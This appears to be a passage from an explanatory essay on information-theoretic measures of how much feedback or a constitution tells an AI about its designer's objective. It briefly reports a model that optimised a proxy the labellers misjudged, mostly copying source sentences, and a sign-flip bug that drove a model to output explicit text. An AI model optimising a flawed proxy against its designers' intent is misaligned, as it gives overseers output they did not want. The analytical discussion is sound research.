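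I(R; data) ≤ H(group)

The size of each group of reward functions that feedback can't distinguish depends on the kind of feedback. Suppose a judge compares whole episodes and makes errors at a rate that depends in a known way on how close the episodes are in total reward. The comparisons can't reveal a bonus that the AI receives on entering a state and loses on leaving it, or any reward for impossible events. If the judge can also compare fragments of episodes, only rewards for impossible events remain undetermined. Comparisons by a judge who never errs leave at least the scale of the rewards undetermined, and watching an expert who always acts optimally leaves much more undetermined.

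Feedback can fit several reward functions, which is harmless if they all lead to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback are good enough for finding the best policy in the environment where the AI learned. The main exception is error-free comparisons. Feedback that is good enough in that environment can still fail in a different one. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and an expert's behaviour shows only that the action is worth 0 on average. The two outcomes could be worth 0 and 0, 10 and −10, or −1,000 and 1,000. This makes no difference during training, but if the action always leads to A after deployment, its true value could be 0, 10 or −1,000.

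Skalse and colleagues prove that, for feedback of this kind, the learned reward can take any value wherever the environment has changed. The result depends on rewards that vary with the outcome as well as the action. Comparisons of episodes avoid this particular failure because the judge sees which outcome occurred. A bit count should therefore measure information about the group of reward functions that lead to acceptable behaviour where the AI will operate, not about one exact function. Skalse and colleagues leave to future work the question of how much information a finite dataset contains about that group.

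### Preferences that conflict or form on the spot

All of this assumes that a reward function exists. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. But preferences may not fit any reward function. Suppose three people rank three policies from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The three majority labels can carry up to three bits, but no set of scores agrees with all three labels, so those bits can't be about the group's scores.

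A person's answers may also depend on how the questions are asked. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values, and a study in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Suppose 80% of people approve of a policy when a survey asks about it first, and 40% when it asks about it second. If half the people get each version, an answer carries 0.12 bits about the order of the questions, which a count of raw bits would include.

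In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, labellers chose the best of four summaries, each of which might be inaccurate, repetitive or incomplete. The researchers found it hard to label these consistently, and suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary instead. After 60,000 labels, their model mostly copied sentences from the source text, yet labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers concluded that the labellers had judged something other than the quality the researchers had in mind, perhaps because copying is quick to check. How much information the labels carried about the objective therefore depends on whether that objective is the labellers' or the researchers'.

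Choosing a target that certainly exists, such as the majority verdict of a named panel after an hour of discussion, avoids the difficulty. Mutual information with that verdict is well defined even if the panel's members had no settled view beforehand. But the bits then measure information about the panel's verdicts, and someone has to decide who sits on the panel and how the discussion runs.

### One bit can reverse everything

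Ziegler and colleagues also report that a code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while they were training a model to write text with a positive tone. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training rewarded low-rated text that stayed close to natural language. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. They call the result "maximally bad output". They were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

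A sign takes one bit to specify. The rest of what the reward model had learned was intact, which made the result worse, because the model needed information about people's judgements to find what they disliked most. Reversing the sign doesn't change mutual information. If r̂ = −r\*, anyone who knows the proxy r̂ can work out the designer's preferences r\*, so I(r\*; r̂) is as high as it can be. A perfectly reversed objective therefore meets the minimum that Marklund and colleagues derived, which is only a necessary condition.

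Information theory has a way to take importance into account. Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon also founded, asks for the smallest number of bits that keeps the expected loss within a limit D:

R(D) = min I(O; B), subject to expected loss(O, B) ≤ D

Here O is the objective and B is the behaviour the AI adopts. The earlier figure of 1.49 bits, for an AI that is allowed to name the wrong rule a quarter of the time, applies when every mistake is equally bad. Now suppose an AI has no idea which of two date formats its designer wants, or whether it should stop a task when told to. The wrong date format has a loss of 1, and the wrong decision about stopping has a loss of 1,000.

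| What the AI learns | Bits | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 500.5 |
| The date format | 1 | 500 |
| Whether to stop | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 0 |

Keeping the expected loss at or below 1 takes about 0.99 bits, nearly all of them about stopping. An algorithmic version of the theory replaces mutual information with the length of the shortest program whose output is close enough to a given object. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* traces this version to work by Vereshchagin and Vitányi in 2010. Task complexity extends this measure from one object to a range of inputs.

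Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, proposed a more direct measure in 1966. He defined the value of information as the expected result of the best decision with it, minus the expected result of the best decision without it. Information that wouldn't change any decision is therefore worth nothing, however many bits it contains. In the example, learning the date format is worth 0.5 and learning whether to stop is worth 500, although each takes one bit.

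However, the value of a bit depends on what other information the AI has. Suppose an AI has a list of scores for possible outcomes, millions of bits long, but doesn't know whether high scores are good or bad and considers both equally likely. Every plan then has an expected value of zero, so the list is worth nothing without the one bit that gives the sign, and that bit is worth nothing without the list. Together they may be worth a great deal, and there is no correct way to divide that value between them.

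These replies answer the objection if somebody can supply the losses. That is a serious condition, because much of what the feedback was supposed to convey is how bad each mistake would be. A designer can assign losses to the mistakes in a particular test, and the resulting figure is useful for those mistakes, but it doesn't cover the ones nobody thought of.

### Bits and meaning

Shannon deliberately left meaning aside. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) recounts that he was concerned with transmitting messages accurately, whatever they meant. A constitution affects a model mainly through its meaning, so a measure that ignores meaning may seem unsuitable.

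Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An outline of a theory of semantic information*, developed the first detailed alternative. The encyclopedia article *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains that they measured a sentence by the possibilities it rules out. If p(s) is the probability that sentence s is true, with all possible worlds equally likely, then

cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = log₂ (1/p(s))

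In the example of eight equally likely rules, the sentence "The rule is among the first four" has a content of 0.5 and carries 1 bit of information. A sentence that names the rule has a content of 0.875 and carries 3 bits. The new measure gives the same numbers of bits as Shannon's theory, and it also needs a complete list of possible worlds. Carnap and Bar-Hillel used a very simple artificial language, in which three predicates already allow 256 worlds, while English allows infinitely many.

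A contradictory specification is a harder case for this measure, which assigns it infinite information even though it gives a model no usable guidance. If a document tells a model to always obey the operator and to never obey the operator, no possible world satisfies it, so p(s) is zero and −log p(s) is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this consequence and described a contradiction as "too informative to be true".

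The philosopher Luciano Floridi avoids this result by requiring information to be true. In his theory, a sentence's informativeness is 1 − Θ², where Θ measures its distance from an exact description of the situation. Contradictions and tautologies both score zero. But an instruction is not true or false in the ordinary sense. One could treat it as a report of what the designer wants, but calculating Θ would then require knowing what the designer wants. Ferguson's *Two paradoxes of semantic information* raises another problem for the truth requirement by constructing statements that theories of this kind must classify as both conveying and not conveying information.

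Fred Dretske took a different approach in 1981, based on causes. Roughly, the concept of a cat carries information about cats because cats usually bring it to mind. But a small dog sometimes brings it to mind too, so the theory has to explain why the concept doesn't mean "cat or small dog". Preference labels raise the same question. A judge may choose a response because it is good or because it is long, so the label could mean "good or long".

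Jerry Fodor answered that the mistakes depend on the correct cases and not the other way round. For example, dogs wouldn't make anyone think of cats if cats didn't. This suggests an experiment for preference labels. If judges favour long responses only because these are usually better, they should stop favouring them once length no longer goes with quality and they have had time to notice. If they continue, length is part of what their labels record. The result would help to interpret the bits but wouldn't change their number.

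Kolchinsky and Wolpert offer a different measure, semantic information, which they define as the information a system has about its environment that causally helps the system to go on existing. To measure it, they imagine scrambling the connection between the system and its environment. Swapping rocks between fields doesn't make them crumble any sooner, but moving birds that have hidden food to another part of the forest makes them more likely to die, because their memory of where they hid it no longer helps them find it. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount that one could preserve without reducing the system's chances of survival, and the remaining bits are meaningless in this sense.

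Information can also have negative value in their theory. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if its senses were scrambled. Similarly, the OpenAI model with the reversed reward would have produced less offensive text if the ratings had been random instead of accurate.

Survival is the wrong standard for a specification, because a designer doesn't want an AI to treat information as meaningful only when it helps the AI keep running. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject goals assigned by an outside observer, because the information would then have meaning for the observer and not for the system. In alignment this is an advantage, since the observer is the designer, whose goal is the one that matters. If a score on the designer's test replaces survival, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition becomes a practical experiment in which the designer scrambles parts of a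 specification to find the smallest part that preserves the score. Kyrychenko and colleagues did something similar when they reduced 58 principles to 15.

### Learners with limited computing power

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory also assigns zero information to every logical truth, and so to every valid deduction. People still learn from proofs, and models still learn from worked examples that follow from a document they have already read, because neither can work out all the consequences of what they know.

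Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for such learners. For data X and a time limit T, they look for the program P that minimises

length of P + E[log₂ (1/P(X))]

among programs that run within the limit. The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's predictions. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the amount of structure that the learner can extract. The second term, for that program, is the time-bounded entropy, which is what still looks random.

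A pseudorandom generator shows how epiplexity differs from older measures. It might expand a 256-bit secret into a million binary digits that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, but for a learner with limited time, it has nearly a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly update by a fixed rule. One rule produced patterns that were easy to predict, another produced apparent randomness, and a third produced a mixture from which the models kept learning. The three programs were almost equally short, so a program's length is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from its output.

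The order of the data also affects these measurements. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the moves before the final position, and then with the final position before the moves. With enough computing power, putting the position first gave higher entropy and higher epiplexity, probably because the model had to work out how the position could have arisen. Shannon's theory gives the same total information for both orders.

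A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. This is the same subtraction that gave 480 bits for the invented run of 8,000 preference labels. The estimate is not a strict bound and is typically several times larger than the result of a more rigorous method, which trains a student model on a teacher model's output and adds up the KL divergences between them. The rigorous method usually takes two to ten times as long. The definition of epiplexity also allows for a learner that already has a pretrained model, the case that matters for alignment, but Finzi and colleagues don't focus on it.

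Epiplexity explains how a million synthetic conversations can teach a model something that a constitution didn't, but it doesn't measure values. Finzi and colleagues state that it ignores whether the structure it measures is relevant to any particular task. If a judge chose between responses by consulting an elaborate horoscope, the labels could have high epiplexity but carry no information about which response was better. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes structure from relevance. When a benchmark provides the hidden variable that a system should learn about, the paper uses mutual information with that variable. When it doesn't, the paper reports a compression measure and doesn't try to estimate the mutual information. Alignment researchers nearly always lack such a variable.

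### The measure that survives

Together, the replies leave one coherent quantity. Let m be the reader, including everything it has already learned and the computing power it may use. Let T be a test that scores the reader's behaviour against the designer's objective, with serious mistakes costing more. Let δ be the required average score, and let p be a prior, which gives the probability of each objective that the designer might have. Then

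N(m, T, δ, p) = min { average length of the message : average score of m on T ≥ δ }

The averages are over the objectives in p, and the minimum is over every way of turning an objective into a message. One has to fix the reader before choosing the objective, because otherwise the two sides could agree that "0" stands for whatever the designer wants. Rate-distortion theory gives lower bounds on N, and any set of messages that works gives an upper bound.

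Changing any of the four inputs can change the answer. In the eight-rule example, the answer ranges from 1 bit to a few hundred bits, depending on the inputs.

N depends on the reader and the test as well as the constitution, so it doesn't justify a statement such as "this constitution contains 50,000 bits of human values". Figures from different readers or tests also can't be added or ranked. For example, the 208 bits that improved a Qwen model's mathematics and the 80 bits of "Do no harm" in Gemini's prompt are not on a common scale. These figures can't be read as percentages of human values either, because there is no agreed total to divide by. A small N doesn't show that the objective is simple, or that the model will behave well in situations that the test leaves out.

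The prior over what people might want is the hardest input to justify. A researcher can name a model, publish a test and set a pass mark, but the probabilities in the prior are largely a matter of choice. Compression studies avoid the problem by measuring the shortest message that gets one model to do a single stated task. Their results therefore don't measure how much anyone has learned about what the designer wants.
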